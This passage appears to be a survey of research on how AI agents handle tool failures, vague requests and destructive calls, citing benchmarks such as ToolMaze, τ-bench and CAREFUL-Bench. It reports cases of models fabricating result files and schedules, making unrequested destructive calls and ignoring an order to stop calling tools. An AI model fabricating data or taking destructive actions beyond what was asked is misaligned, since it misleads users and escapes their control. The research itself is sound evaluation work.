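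*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced *ToolMaze*, a benchmark that also varies how long a failure lasts. It has 400 tasks that use 270 simulated tools. The models attempted each task without faults, with an error that went away after one call, with a permanent error, and with temporarily or permanently wrong data. After a permanent failure, the model had to find another way to complete the task, or stop if none existed. Each model also ran with a prompt that warned of tool failures and described how to respond. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, without and then with that prompt.

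| Model | No fault | Temporary error | Permanent error | Temporary wrong data | Permanent wrong data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 49 → 76 | 27 → 40 | 6 → 28 | 6 → 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71 | 60 → 65 | 30 → 43 | 7 → 43 | 9 → 34 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 57 | 37 → 44 | 23 → 25 | 10 → 9 | 7 → 9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42 | 42 → 49 | 19 → 24 | 3 → 10 | 2 → 6 |

Given the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved almost as many tasks when there was a temporary error as when there was no fault. Wrong data remained much harder for every model to handle, even when repeating the call would have been enough. Zhu and colleagues also found that larger open-weight models improved far more in ordinary task success than in recovery, but they compared only six models, which differ in more than size.

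A request can go unfulfilled even when every tool works correctly. *One Readout, Many Repairs* (Xia, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that handled labels in the issue tracker Linear but never attached the requested one to the issue. Fixing this requires adding the missing operation. In another case, a model posted a Slack message that mentioned a colleague in plain text instead of the structured format the task required, which can be fixed by changing only an argument.

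The program ReCommit ranks possible sets of operations once and then tries different ways of carrying out each set. With three attempts per task, it repaired 76% more failures than the best comparable method that used a model with 8 billion parameters. However, each attempt started from a restored copy of the original environment, which isn't possible once an airline has charged a card. The score also counts a task as repaired if any attempt succeeded, but the program gets no signal showing which one did.

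### Reflexion and self-correction

Researchers hoped early on that models could learn from failures by writing about them. In *Reflexion* (2023), a model attempts a task and receives feedback from the environment, which may be no more than "failed". It then writes a short explanation of what went wrong, which is added to the prompt for its next attempt at the same task. The model thus improves without changes to its parameters. Success rose by 22 percentage points on the household game ALFWorld over 12 rounds, by 20% on HotPotQA questions and by up to 11% on Python programming tasks. Developers have since trained models on such reflections.

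The method needs a signal that the attempt failed and a chance to start again. The results were much worse without the signal. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reported that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and recommended using sources such as code execution, search engines and calculators. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reported that models had difficulty finding mistakes but could correct them when given their location.

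An error message from a tool often provides this information. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2025) built *CRITICTOOL* to test whether models can use it. They first counted how often models recovered from errors in four existing tests. GPT-4o recovered in 17% of cases on API-Bank, 22% on NESTFUL, 29% on BFCL and 54% on T-Eval. *CRITICTOOL* stops a task just after an error. If the model caused the error, the model has to recognize and correct it. If the tool failed, the model has to retry a limited number of times and then either move on to the next part of the task or ask the user for guidance.

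GPT-4o scored 79 out of 100 for recognizing whether it had made an error and 80 for correcting the arguments, but only 21 for retrying after a tool failure. It scored 92 for not getting stuck in repetition, compared with 56 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, had particular trouble after calling the wrong tool with valid arguments, because the tool then returned no error.

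Later work still finds little benefit from asking models in general terms to criticize themselves. Kraishan added a line telling the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check each result against their expectations. They detected 59.6% of the cases with altered data, compared with 60.6% without the line. Li asked four models to reflect after every tool error, and none of them completed more tasks without duplicates. ToolMaze's warning did help, and unlike these instructions, it described what might go wrong and what to do about it. A warning can also work better when checking is the model's only task. In a 2024 experiment that Kraishan cites, a short disclaimer helped models spot silent errors when they were asked to judge single outputs.

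Whether a model corrects a wrong claim may also depend on where the claim appears to come from. Woo and colleagues cite an experiment that presented the same wrong claim either as the model's own thought or as text from another source, such as the user or a tool. On mathematics and logic tasks, models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was presented as coming from another source. The 2023 finding that outside feedback helps more than unaided self-criticism therefore still holds for these tasks. Tests of tool use point the same way but cover only a few prompts and models.

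### Finding another route: Hell or High Water

After a permanent error, the model has to look for a different way to do the task. Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Hell or High Water*, tested this using 4,450 functions and 830 questions about databases. Each question has at least two solutions, one with a single function and one that combines several. The model searches for functions by describing what it needs, then writes code to call them. In one of the two conditions compared, the environment disabled the first suitable function the model called and returned an error telling it to try a different one. At least one other solution always still worked.

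The five main models belong to the 2024 generation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No failures | First route disabled | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4 | 41.1 | −30.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 38.4 | −22.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 38.9 | −25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3 | 23.3 | −19.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.1 | 35.3 | −28.8 |

Each model thus lost between 37% and 45% of its correct answers, although the error message was clear. The models mainly had trouble finding the second route. In 53% to 66% of the failures, the right function never appeared in the model's search results, and in another 12% to 26% it appeared but the model did not use it. When Qwen2.5 received only the three functions relevant to a question, disabling one of them hardly lowered its score.

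Larger models answered more questions but were no better at handling a disabled function. When Wang and colleagues gave the models only functions that could not answer the question, Llama 3.3 often stopped early, while Qwen2.5 usually continued until it ran out of steps.

The experiment did not include the strongest models of its time, and Wang and colleagues tried reasoning models only in preliminary runs. ToolMaze suggests that the problem persisted beyond the 2024 generation of models. Even with the warning, the nine models it tested recovered from 38% of permanent errors on average, compared with 81% of temporary ones.

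### Errors that contain the fix: Self-Reflective APIs

For a fixable error, the tool often knows what the model should have written. Canedo and Chethan (2026), in *Self-Reflective APIs*, tested whether it helps to include this in the error. Suppose the airline requires flight IDs in a form that the model has never seen. A helpful error could look like this:

```json
{
  "error": "invalid_flight_id",
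  "message": "The flight ID must include the departure date.",
  "suggestion": { "flight_id": "BD412-20261212" }
}
```

The model can copy the suggested value into its next call instead of having to guess from the error message how to write the date.

Canedo and Chethan built a service that converts recipes and enforces rules a model is unlikely to know, such as which brand of flour is acceptable for people with coeliac disease. Three models each attempted ten tasks three times, with up to five retries. After an error, the service returned a general failure message, a plain-English explanation of the broken rule, or that explanation plus machine-readable values for the next attempt. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

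| Model | General message | Explanation | Explanation and suggested values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0 | 60.0 | 96.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.7 | 46.7 | 86.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.0 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

The suggested values raised the success rate by 36.7 and 40.0 percentage points for the two Claude models (p = 0.0011 and 0.0022). The gain of 13.3 points for GPT-4o mini could easily be due to chance (p = 0.435). The 30 attempts behind each figure repeat the same ten tasks, so they are not independent, and these p-values probably overstate the certainty. The Claude models also needed about half as many tokens per success, because they made fewer failed attempts. The hardest task broke three rules at once. No model solved it with the explanation alone, but with suggested values they solved it in seven of nine attempts.

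The paper's subtitle, *Structure Beats Verbosity for AI Agent Recovery*, credits the machine-readable format, but the experiment doesn't isolate the format's effect, because the suggestions contained the correct values and the explanations deliberately left them out. In an earlier version, the explanations also contained the values, and the two kinds of error gave roughly equal results. That comparison is flawed too, because the prompts gave away some answers, but it suggests that the information matters more than the format.

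Canedo and Chethan repeated the test with an invented billing service. All three models succeeded every time with suggested values, compared with 47.8% of attempts with explanations. This includes GPT-4o mini, so it can use such suggestions despite its weak result with recipes. But the researchers wrote the billing rules themselves, and warn that these may be unusually easy to turn into suggestions.

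### Where the error appears: Same Error, Different Recovery

Woo and colleagues studied whether it matters where in the conversation an error appears. They tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, always choosing each model's most probable output so that reruns gave the same result. Their first study gave six models simulated tasks with transient, fixable and unrecoverable errors. When the error appeared in the tool's result, as it normally does, five of the six models repeated the call after at most 37% of transient errors, and one of the five never did. These five also corrected between 2% and 80% of the fixable calls.

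Woo and colleagues then replaced the failed call and its result in the conversation with a note restating the call and the error. One version of the note also included a sentence on what to do, such as retrying a temporary failure. With the note, the same five models almost always repeated or corrected the call as they should, but Llama-3.1-8B no longer stopped after unrecoverable errors. It kept calling tools in all 60 cases even when explicitly ordered to call no more. When the failed call stayed in the conversation and a new user message followed it, the model stopped in 59 of 60 cases.

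A second study confirmed this with a larger model. Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly in 95% of cases with the ordinary error, 2% when the note replaced the failed call, and 100% when the note followed the failed call in a new user message. Most other models did about equally well with the note in either place. On failures inserted into real programming sessions, the note in a new message raised the share of correct next actions by 34 percentage points over the ordinary error, though this test covered only two models.

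The third study built this note into the software that runs the model. The software recognized and classified each error itself, using fixed rules about the wording. On ToolMaze tasks with error messages, success rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. Most of the gain came from temporary errors, on which Qwen3-8B, for example, went from 3% to 43%. The note cannot help with wrong data, because the software doesn't recognize it as a failure.

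On Loud/Quiet, the note had no measurable effect, with changes of −1.1 and +0.5 points. The note changes a single step, whereas Loud/Quiet compares the environment at the end of a long task. Kraishan had also found that timeouts and renamed parameters barely affected that final state, so there was little for the note to improve. Missing tools did affect the final state, but the rules classified that error as ambiguous and gave no advice.

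Classifying errors more accurately would probably help more than placing the advice better. The rules gave correct advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's error messages, wrong advice for 3.9% and none for the rest. When the software was given the exact type of each fault, success rose by another 16.8 and 18.5 points, even though the advice appeared in the ordinary tool result.

Woo and colleagues also gave a programming agent, Qwen Code, six tasks that required data from an online service. In one condition, the service refused access, so the agent could only report the problem. The table shows how the agent responded when run on each of two models.

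| Model | Note | Reported the problem | Wrote a result file | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 67% | 33% | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 50% | 50% | 3.8 |
| Both models | Yes | 100% | 0% | 1 |

The agent had no access to the data, so it must have made up the contents of these files. A user who found one would have no obvious reason to doubt it. The percentages are based on six runs per model. When errors were temporary, the note raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 50% to 100% but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 50% to 33%, or from three successful runs to two.

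### What designers can do

Tool designers can make it easier for a model to respond correctly to a failed call. Each error should include its kind, whether a retry is safe, and any value that the tool can supply and the model needs. If the error is permanent, it can also name another tool that does the same job, so that the model doesn't have to search for one as the models in *Hell or High Water* did. Every write that is unsafe to repeat should accept an idempotency key. The tool also needs a way to look up what happened to a request, with documented limits on how out of date that information may be and how long a request may be in transit. To help detect silent failures, results should include details that the model or harness can compare with the request. For example, if `search_flights` returns a date with every flight, a program can detect when a search for Saturday returns Friday's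 flights.

A harness designer decides what happens before and after the model sees an error. Automatic retries should cover only calls that read data and writes that carry a key. For `change_flight`, the harness could proceed as follows:

1. It creates one key when the model first asks for the change to BD412, and replaces any other key that the model supplies for the same change.
2. If the call times out, it sends the call again with the same key, up to a fixed limit.
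3. If there is still no answer, it tells the model that the outcome is unknown. It keeps the failed call in the conversation.
4. The model checks the booking. If BD412 doesn't appear, it tells the customer that the change is unconfirmed and passes the case to the airline's staff.

Developers should not tell the model that the harness can do more than it can. Li tested a harness with a notice that it would check before any repeated write. GPT-6 Sol then asked a human less often, and its duplicates from delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%, because the harness could not detect those requests either. Woo and colleagues point out that putting an error note in a user message gives text from a tool the authority of the user, and an attacker could hide instructions in that text. Keys and checks also don't replace asking the customer to confirm a destructive call before the model makes it.

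The evidence for idempotency keys is the strongest. A proof supports it, and Li tested recent frontier models, though only on simulated services. The evidence on how to word and place error messages comes from small tests or from open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters. Several companies already offer software that handles tool errors. For example, Google's Agent Development Kit can retry a failed tool up to three times, advising the model to reflect. In October 2026, Woo and colleagues searched for controlled tests of such software and found none.

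No remedy for silent failures is close to reliable yet. Woo and colleagues describe one approach that checks each tool result against expected properties and attaches a message if the result violates one. It raised ToolMaze success from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models, but someone first has to write down what a correct result looks like. The experiments on silent failures inserted the faults on purpose, so they don't measure how often a working service returns wrong data.

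## Working with a user over several rounds

In most of the tasks described so far, the model received one complete request and then worked alone with its tools. Real customers leave out details, change their minds, refer to earlier parts of the conversation and ask for things that the company's rules forbid. Some actions they request, such as payments and cancellations, cannot be undone, so the model also has to judge whether it has permission to take them.

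### The flight change over three turns

Suppose the airline gives its assistant two written rules: customers can't change basic economy tickets, and the assistant must state the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it. `change_flight` checks neither rule, so the airline relies on the model to apply them. This time the customer starts with a vaguer request.

| Turn | The customer's message | What the model should do |
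|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks to fly on Saturday instead of Friday and gives the code K7Q2MX, but no time of day or budget | Read the booking, check the ticket type, search Saturday's flights, list all three with their extra cost and ask which one suits |
| 2 | Asks for the cheapest | Name BD420 at 15:20 for $17 more and ask for a yes |
| 3 | Remembers an appointment, now wants to leave in the morning for at most $80 more, and tells the model to go ahead | Return to the results from turn 1 and pick out BD412 at 09:35 for $54 more |

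In turn 1, it makes sense for the model to search without first asking about times and budget, because a search changes nothing and its results give the customer concrete options. In turn 3, a model that treats "go ahead" as the answer to its last question would book BD420, which leaves in the afternoon.

Once the model has found BD412, its next step is debatable. The customer has seen this flight's time and price and has approved a change, so it could call `change_flight` at once. Under a strict reading of the airline's rule, the model must first name BD412 and wait for another yes, so the customer needs a fourth turn. Tests of tool use differ in which response they count as correct.

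### Rules and a simulated customer: τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Each has a database, a set of tools and a written policy. The airline has 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 13 tools. The simulated customer, originally played by GPT-4, follows a private instruction and sees the assistant's messages but not its tool calls.

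In one shop task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's rules allow only one return or exchange per order. Under the private instruction, the customer then prefers whichever option saves more money but wants to hear both amounts. The model therefore has to return only the bottle and state both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64.

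Each instruction allows only one correct outcome, so a program can score the result however the conversation goes. The program compares the final database with the correct one and searches the assistant's messages for the required information.

The airline's policy contains both rules from the flight example, but its tools don't check whether a ticket is basic economy. In one task, the model has to refuse to change a basic economy ticket and instead offer to cancel it and book a new one. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a model that makes the right change without asking still passes, even though it has broken the policy.

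In 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, solved 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. In one experiment, removing the written policy lowered its score from 33% to 11% on the airline tasks but only from 61% to 57% on the shop tasks. Common sense was apparently enough for most of the shop tasks it could solve, so a test of rule-following needs rules that a model can't guess.

Yao and colleagues also examined 36 failed shop conversations. In just over half, GPT-4o passed a wrong argument to a tool or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In a quarter, it made a wrong decision, such as exchanging one item right away when the customer had more to exchange and the rules allowed only one exchange. In the rest, it completed only part of the request. For example, one customer wanted to correct the address on all their orders, and the model stopped after checking one. Later tests,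 including T1-Bench by Winata and colleagues, also combined a simulated customer, a written policy and working tools.

### When the customer has to act: τ²-bench

Sometimes the customer has to do part of the work. For example, an airline's assistant can't approve a payment in the customer's banking app. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone company scenario in which both the model and the customer have tools. The model's 13 tools look up and change the customer's account, while the simulated customer's 30 tools read and change the settings of a simulated phone. If mobile data doesn't work abroad, the model may have to enable roaming on the account and then tell the customer how to switch off airplane mode. The model can't see the phone, so it has to ask what the status bar shows.

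A program creates the tasks by combining small faults. Each fault comes with a function that causes it, the calls that repair it and a check that the repair worked. The combinations give 2,285 possible tasks, and the test uses 114 of them.

To measure how working through a customer affects success, Barres and colleagues also had two models work alone with both sets of tools. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower with a customer than alone, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. Communication may not explain the whole gap, because the models working alone also received a written summary of the problem and the criteria for success. Long tasks were difficult in both conditions. With a customer, the success rate was close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions.

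The simulated customer's behavior also affects how well the models perform. Some tasks described the customer as a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable with everyday phone functions, and others as a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered by technical terms. The models tended to do better with the administrator.

The simulated customer also makes mistakes. Human reviewers found at least one in 47% of the airline conversations they read, 40% of the shop conversations and 16% of the telephone conversations. The mistake made the task impossible for the assistant in 13% of the airline conversations, 12% of the shop conversations and 6% of the telephone conversations. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower rates in the telephone conversations to the simulated phone, which limits what the customer can do and report.

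### Hidden conditions and milestones: ToolSandbox

A call can also fail because of a condition the user never mentioned. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues at Apple, 2024) tests this with a simulated phone assistant that has 34 tools. In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message while cellular service is off. `send_message` returns a connection error, and the model has to switch the service on and try again. If the phone is in low battery mode, switching on the service fails too, so the model has to turn off low battery mode first, then switch on the service and resend the message. The airline's assistant would face a similar problem if a customer had already checked in for Friday and the system refused to change the flight until someone cancelled the check-in.

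GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus scored 69 and 75 out of 100 on such tasks, while the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet scored 83 and 85. The larger models more often sent several calls at once even when one depended on another.

ToolSandbox scores the path as well as the result. For each scenario, its developers list milestones, which are events that must happen, and the order they must follow. The text message has four:

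1. The phone's settings show that cellular service is on.
2. The model calls `search_contacts` with the right arguments, before or after milestone 1.
3. The model calls `send_message` with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains the right text to the right number, after milestone 3.

A program rates how closely each event in the trajectory matches each milestone, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then pairs events with milestones to get the highest average rating while respecting the order. This average is the score, but the score drops to zero if the model hits a minefield, which is an event that must not happen. In one scenario, the developers withheld the tool that returns the current time, so the model couldn't calculate a time difference. GPT-4 made up the time, called the calculation tool and scored zero.

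Milestones give partial credit and allow several routes to the goal, but writing them takes experts who know which steps are unavoidable. The weakness of minefields is that a model can avoid them all by making no calls. On the tasks with a missing tool, the small Mistral 7B scored 77 and GPT-4o scored 42, although Mistral 7B was far worse on nearly everything else. Lu and colleagues attribute its high score to its failure to call tools.

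Their test also includes cases in which the model should ask the user a question. When a search returned several places that matched the request, one model took the first without asking. The test does not cover whether a model asks the user to confirm an important action, which Lu and colleagues list as a limitation.

### Vague requests and follow-ups: ToolTurns

Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) classify the requests that an assistant can't carry out as they stand. Some are ambiguous. A customer with two bookings may ask to change "that one" without making clear which they mean. "A later flight" could mean later the same day or on a later date. A customer who asks for "Saturday the 13th" when Saturday is the 12th contradicts themselves. Other requests are clear but ask for an action, an option or a whole area of service that the assistant doesn't support. The assistant can resolve an ambiguous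 request by asking a question, but if a request is unsupported, it has to explain the limits of its service or pass the customer to a person.

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, November 2026) tests how models handle vague requests and the follow-up requests that come after them. The benchmark has 2,620 conversations that draw on 1,827 tools. Each begins with a request that leaves out two to four details. In one, the simulated user wants to know the date of a "big game" they have heard about. The user means a Los Angeles Lakers basketball game in October but says so only when asked. After the model answers, the user makes two follow-up requests that build on the conversation.

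The evaluation covered nine models, but none of the latest flagships. GPT-OSS, one of the nine, also judged whether each answer fully met the request. The table shows success rates for six of the models.

| Model | First request | First follow-up | Second follow-up | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.1 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 37.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.5 | 65.5 | 63.5 | 36.4 |
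| GPT-4.1 mini | 67.7 | 63.9 | 62.0 | 33.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 57.6 | 55.9 | 55.5 | 26.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.2 | 51.5 | 49.0 | 24.9 |

Claude Opus 4.8 did best, resolving 69.6% of all requests but only 39.8% of whole conversations. Much of this gap is to be expected, because a model that succeeds independently on 69.6% of requests would get all three in a conversation right 34% of the time. All nine models scored lower on both follow-ups than on the first request.

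Some of this drop may come from the judging rather than from the models losing track of the conversation. For each request, the judge was given only the tool results that the model obtained while working on that request. In one conversation, a tool reported that the user's wallet held 2.50 units of the cryptocurrency ether, and Gemma 4 passed this on correctly. The user then asked for a breakdown of the wallet, a second tool returned an empty list, and Gemma repeated the earlier figure. The judge called the figure fabricated because it had not been given the first tool's result. Gemma's answer was still questionable, since it ignored the conflict between the two results. Gholami and colleagues have not measured how much of the drop comes from withholding earlier results from the judge.

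GPT-OSS's large drop has another cause. In 56% of its conversations, it wrote an answer as ordinary text instead of making the call that closes a request. The request stayed open, the simulated user kept talking, and the judge scored the last answer.

The question about the big game shows how differently models handle a vague request. Gemma 4 asked which sport or game the user meant, ignored a tool that returned another team's games, and found October dates through a web search. GPT-4o mini asked nothing and reported a playoff game in July. GPT-OSS asked, but its searches returned no dates, so it made up a schedule and attributed it to the league's website. The simulated user believed the schedule and asked about one of the invented games. Claude Opus 4.8 asked, found a date and said it couldn't confirm the starting time. The judge failed this answer too, because the user wanted both the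 date and the time.

In this test, how well a model converses is a poor guide to whether it resolves requests. The judge also rated whole conversations for qualities such as consistency and efficiency, and GPT-5.4 mini got the highest overall rating but resolved the second-fewest requests. It handled 28% of the first requests without calling any data tool and succeeded on fewer than half of those.

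### The habits of real users

Yu, Liu and colleagues (ICLR 2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, argue that ordinary user behaviour is harder for models than artificially complicated tasks. Their benchmark, WildToolBench, reproduces habits they found in real user logs. People put several simple requests into one message, leave out information they gave earlier, and switch between new tasks, explanations and small talk.

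The benchmark has 256 conversations with four tasks each. Language models wrote the first drafts in the style of the logs, and people then checked them and marked the correct tool calls. The 57 models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The table shows the percentage of tasks that three of the 57 each got right, by task type and position in the conversation.

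| Model | One call needed | Several calls needed | Model should ask | No tool needed | First task | Fourth task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 56.6 | 40.2 | 52.3 | 94.9 | 78.1 | 50.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.2 | 43.8 | 41.8 | 80.5 | 71.1 | 44.5 |
| GPT-5 | 46.1 | 34.4 | 31.6 | 84.4 | 62.1 | 39.1 |

The models mostly recognized small talk and questions they could answer themselves. But when a request lacked a necessary detail, they often called a tool instead of asking for it. No model scored above 50% when the missing detail was several turns back.

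Accuracy also fell as the type of task changed more often within a conversation, sometimes by 30 points. Yu and colleagues suggest that this happens because conversations with frequent changes contain harder requests and because models tend to repeat what they did before. A model that has just called a tool is more likely to call one again, even if the next message needs only a reply.

No model completed more than 15% of the conversations without an error. Gemini 2.0 Thinking completed 14.5%, which is close to what its score on individual tasks would predict. It solved 61.0% of those tasks, and at that rate it would get four independent tasks in a row right 13.9% of the time. The scores by type and position are better evidence of which tasks were difficult for the models.

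### Destructive calls and permission: CAREFUL-Bench

A wrong payment or deletion can do lasting damage, while a wrong question only wastes a little time. *CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) examined how models treat calls that can do such damage, using the multi-turn tasks of BFCL. BFCL checks the state of simulated services after each turn and ignores unnecessary calls that leave that state unchanged.

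A program first ran each of BFCL's 128 functions many times and compared the state of the service before and after to establish what the function does. Seventy-nine functions never changed the state, so they only read. The other 49 write, and 33 of these are idempotent.

The results were sometimes surprising. Deleting a file is idempotent because a second attempt fails harmlessly, while copying a file is not.

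Kovalenko and Redchych call a write destructive if nobody can undo it or if it affects someone else, for example by erasing data, sending a message, spending money or braking a car. The program could not make this judgment, so two people and two Claude models labelled the functions independently. They agreed fairly well but disagreed on cases such as overwriting a file, removing an empty folder and filing a support ticket. The final list contains the 24 functions that at least one of them labelled destructive.

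Kovalenko and Redchych then counted the destructive calls that went beyond those in BFCL's reference solution. Under the official scoring, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, an open-weight model built for tool use, ranked first of the 13 models they tested, passing 77.0% of the basic conversations. When conversations with such extra calls counted as failures, its score fell to 62.5%, below Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose score fell from 71.5% to 69.0%.

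These unrequested calls were most frequent when a necessary function was missing. The table compares two sets of 200 conversations.

| Model | Unrequested destructive calls, basic conversations | Unrequested destructive calls, needed function missing |
|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2-3B | 17 | 129 |
| Granite-3.2-8B | 21 | 118 |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 48 | 104 |

The models apparently used a destructive function in place of the missing one. A developer can reduce this risk by withholding destructive tools that the current task can't require.

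MCP lets developers mark a tool as read-only, destructive or idempotent. Kovalenko and Redchych added these hints to the function descriptions and retested eight models. Accuracy changed by at most 1.9 points, and no change was statistically significant. Unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three models and rose for five. However, the prompt didn't tell the models what to do with the hints. An explicit instruction, such as "ask before any call marked destructive", might work better.

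BFCL's scripted user never answers questions, so Kovalenko and Redchych built a version in which the user does. This user approves a proposal that matches the reference solution, refuses other destructive actions, and repeats the request if the model asks for clarification. Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 4.4 points on average (p = 0.003), mainly in the conversations where the user had answered. Models that rarely asked gained nothing. Two small Qwen models did ask, but often failed to act on the answer. The smaller one received 143 approvals and made no call after 110 of them.

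The gains came from questions about what the user wanted, while requests for permission remained rare. Of the 712 conversations that require a destructive call, Haiku completed 6 with confirmation for every destructive call and none that the user hadn't requested. No other model did this in more than 1 conversation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did it in none, though it ran on only 178 of the conversations because of cost.

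In these results, models seldom ask for permission on their own initiative. The prompts contained no rule to ask, so the study didn't test whether models would follow one. BFCL's users also state exactly what they want, so many people would consider a further question unnecessary. The study left out the largest Claude models, and its scripted user approves a proposal that names the right function even if the arguments are wrong.

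### Is asking caution or failure?

If a customer writes "cancel my booking", the model can ask "Are you sure?" or cancel it immediately. One argument for cancelling immediately is that the customer has already decided and answering a question takes time. A confirmation also protects customers only if they read it carefully. In one τ-bench conversation, the simulated customer approved the lamp the assistant recommended without checking whether it had the right features.

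Asking the customer to confirm is useful because the model may have misunderstood. If the question mentions BD420 and 15:20, the customer has a last chance to notice that this is the afternoon flight. Even a customer who gives a clear order may be mistaken, for example by not knowing that the airline won't refund the ticket.

The two sides mainly disagree about quantities. Let p be the probability that the action is not what the customer wants, L the loss if the model carries it out anyway, and c the cost of a question. If the customer always notices the mistake, asking pays when

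p × L > c

Neither always asking the user before a call nor never asking is right for every call, because the loss from a mistake varies. Suppose the model picks the wrong flight in 2% of cases and correcting this costs $150. Asking first then saves $3 on average, which may or may not justify an extra turn. If the ticket is non-refundable and costs $2,000, asking saves $40 on average and is clearly worthwhile. A mistaken search loses practically nothing, so the model should search without asking.

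Tests rarely weigh these costs. The way each one computes its score determines whether a question helps or hurts the model:

| Test | Question about a missing detail | Request for permission |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL | Fails the turn, unless the test withheld something on purpose | Fails the turn if the reference solution makes a call |
| τ-bench | The simulated customer answers | The policy requires it, but the score doesn't check it |
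| ToolSandbox | The simulated user answers | Not covered |
| ToolTurns | The simulated user reveals the detail | Not scored |
| WildToolBench | Correct only in tasks designed for it | Not a separate category |
| CAREFUL-Bench | The scripted user answers | Scored separately |

In 322 of the 734 turns in BFCL's basic set, the reference solution makes a destructive call without confirmation, so a model that asks first fails those turns. In earlier work, Kovalenko and Redchych trained a model to confirm destructive calls, which lowered its BFCL score by about 1.5 points. A developer who trains for a high score on such a test therefore has a reason to discourage these questions. τ-bench neither penalizes nor rewards them. By contrast, according to Kovalenko and Redchych, ST-WebAgentBench, a test of tasks on websites, credits a model only if it completes the task within the policies, which include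 user consent.

A company that deploys a model can enforce confirmation in the surrounding software, as Lu and colleagues suggest, instead of leaving this decision to the model. The airline's harness could hold every `change_flight` call, show the customer the flight, time and price from the call's arguments, and release the call only if the customer agrees. In turn 3 of the example, the customer would approve BD412 at 09:35 for $54, and that approval wouldn't cover any other flight. The model would still have to decide when a request is too vague to act on, because a harness can't detect a missing preference from the arguments alone.

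## Training models to use tools

Long sequences of tool calls are rare in internet text, so a model learns little about them during pretraining. Developers therefore add two training stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate records of successfully completed tasks. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks itself, a program checks the results, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely.

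### Fine-tuning on recorded trajectories

The recordings often come from a stronger model, the teacher. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to teach smaller Qwen3.5 models. The teacher had up to four attempts at each task, and a program checked each result. The study kept the first successful attempt and dropped the task if all four failed. Other researchers call this kind of filtering rejection fine-tuning.

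The filter removes only the errors that the check can detect. If the airline's program checks only the final booking, it will accept a trajectory in which the teacher chose the right flight but never asked the customer to confirm. A model that imitates this trajectory learns to book without asking for confirmation.

During fine-tuning, the model reads a trajectory and predicts each token from those before it. The loss measures how badly it predicts, and training lowers this value:

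L = −Σ log π(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over the tokens the teacher wrote

In the flight example, the sum includes the tokens of `get_booking("K7Q2MX")` and of the message that offers BD412. It leaves out the booking that the airline's system returned and the customer's reply, although the model still reads both as context. In real use the model never has to write a tool's result, and training it to write plausible fares could teach it to make them up instead of calling the tool. In the Apple data, 721 million of 5.9 billion tokens, or 12%, were reasoning and actions that counted towards the loss.

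### Making environments in bulk

Nobody can let a model practise `change_flight` thousands of times on a working airline. One substitute is a language model that makes up the tools' replies. NVIDIA used such simulated tools for Nemotron-Agentic, a dataset of 335,000 trajectories. But a simulated airline may lose track of its own state, for example by showing the old flight after a change. Several projects from 2026 instead have a language model write each environment as working code with a database. In SynthAPI, the pipeline that Szot and colleagues built, the steps are as follows:

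1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, invents an app in one of eight categories, such as shopping, finance or messaging, and lists what a user can do in it.
2. It defines the app's database and writes Python functions that read or change the data. These functions are the tools.
3. It writes tasks that draw on a few of the app's features. For each task it also writes a verifier, a program that examines the database and decides whether the task is complete.
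4. It fills the database with the minimum that the task requires and then adds distractor data, such as other customers and products.
5. It writes a solver, a program that completes the task. The pipeline keeps the task only if the verifier rejects the untouched database and accepts it after the solver has run.

The last step removes impossible tasks and verifiers that accept everything, but it may miss a verifier that is slightly too lenient. If the task were to move booking K7Q2MX to flight BD412, a verifier that accepted any Saturday flight would pass, because the pipeline tests it only on the untouched database and one correct solution.

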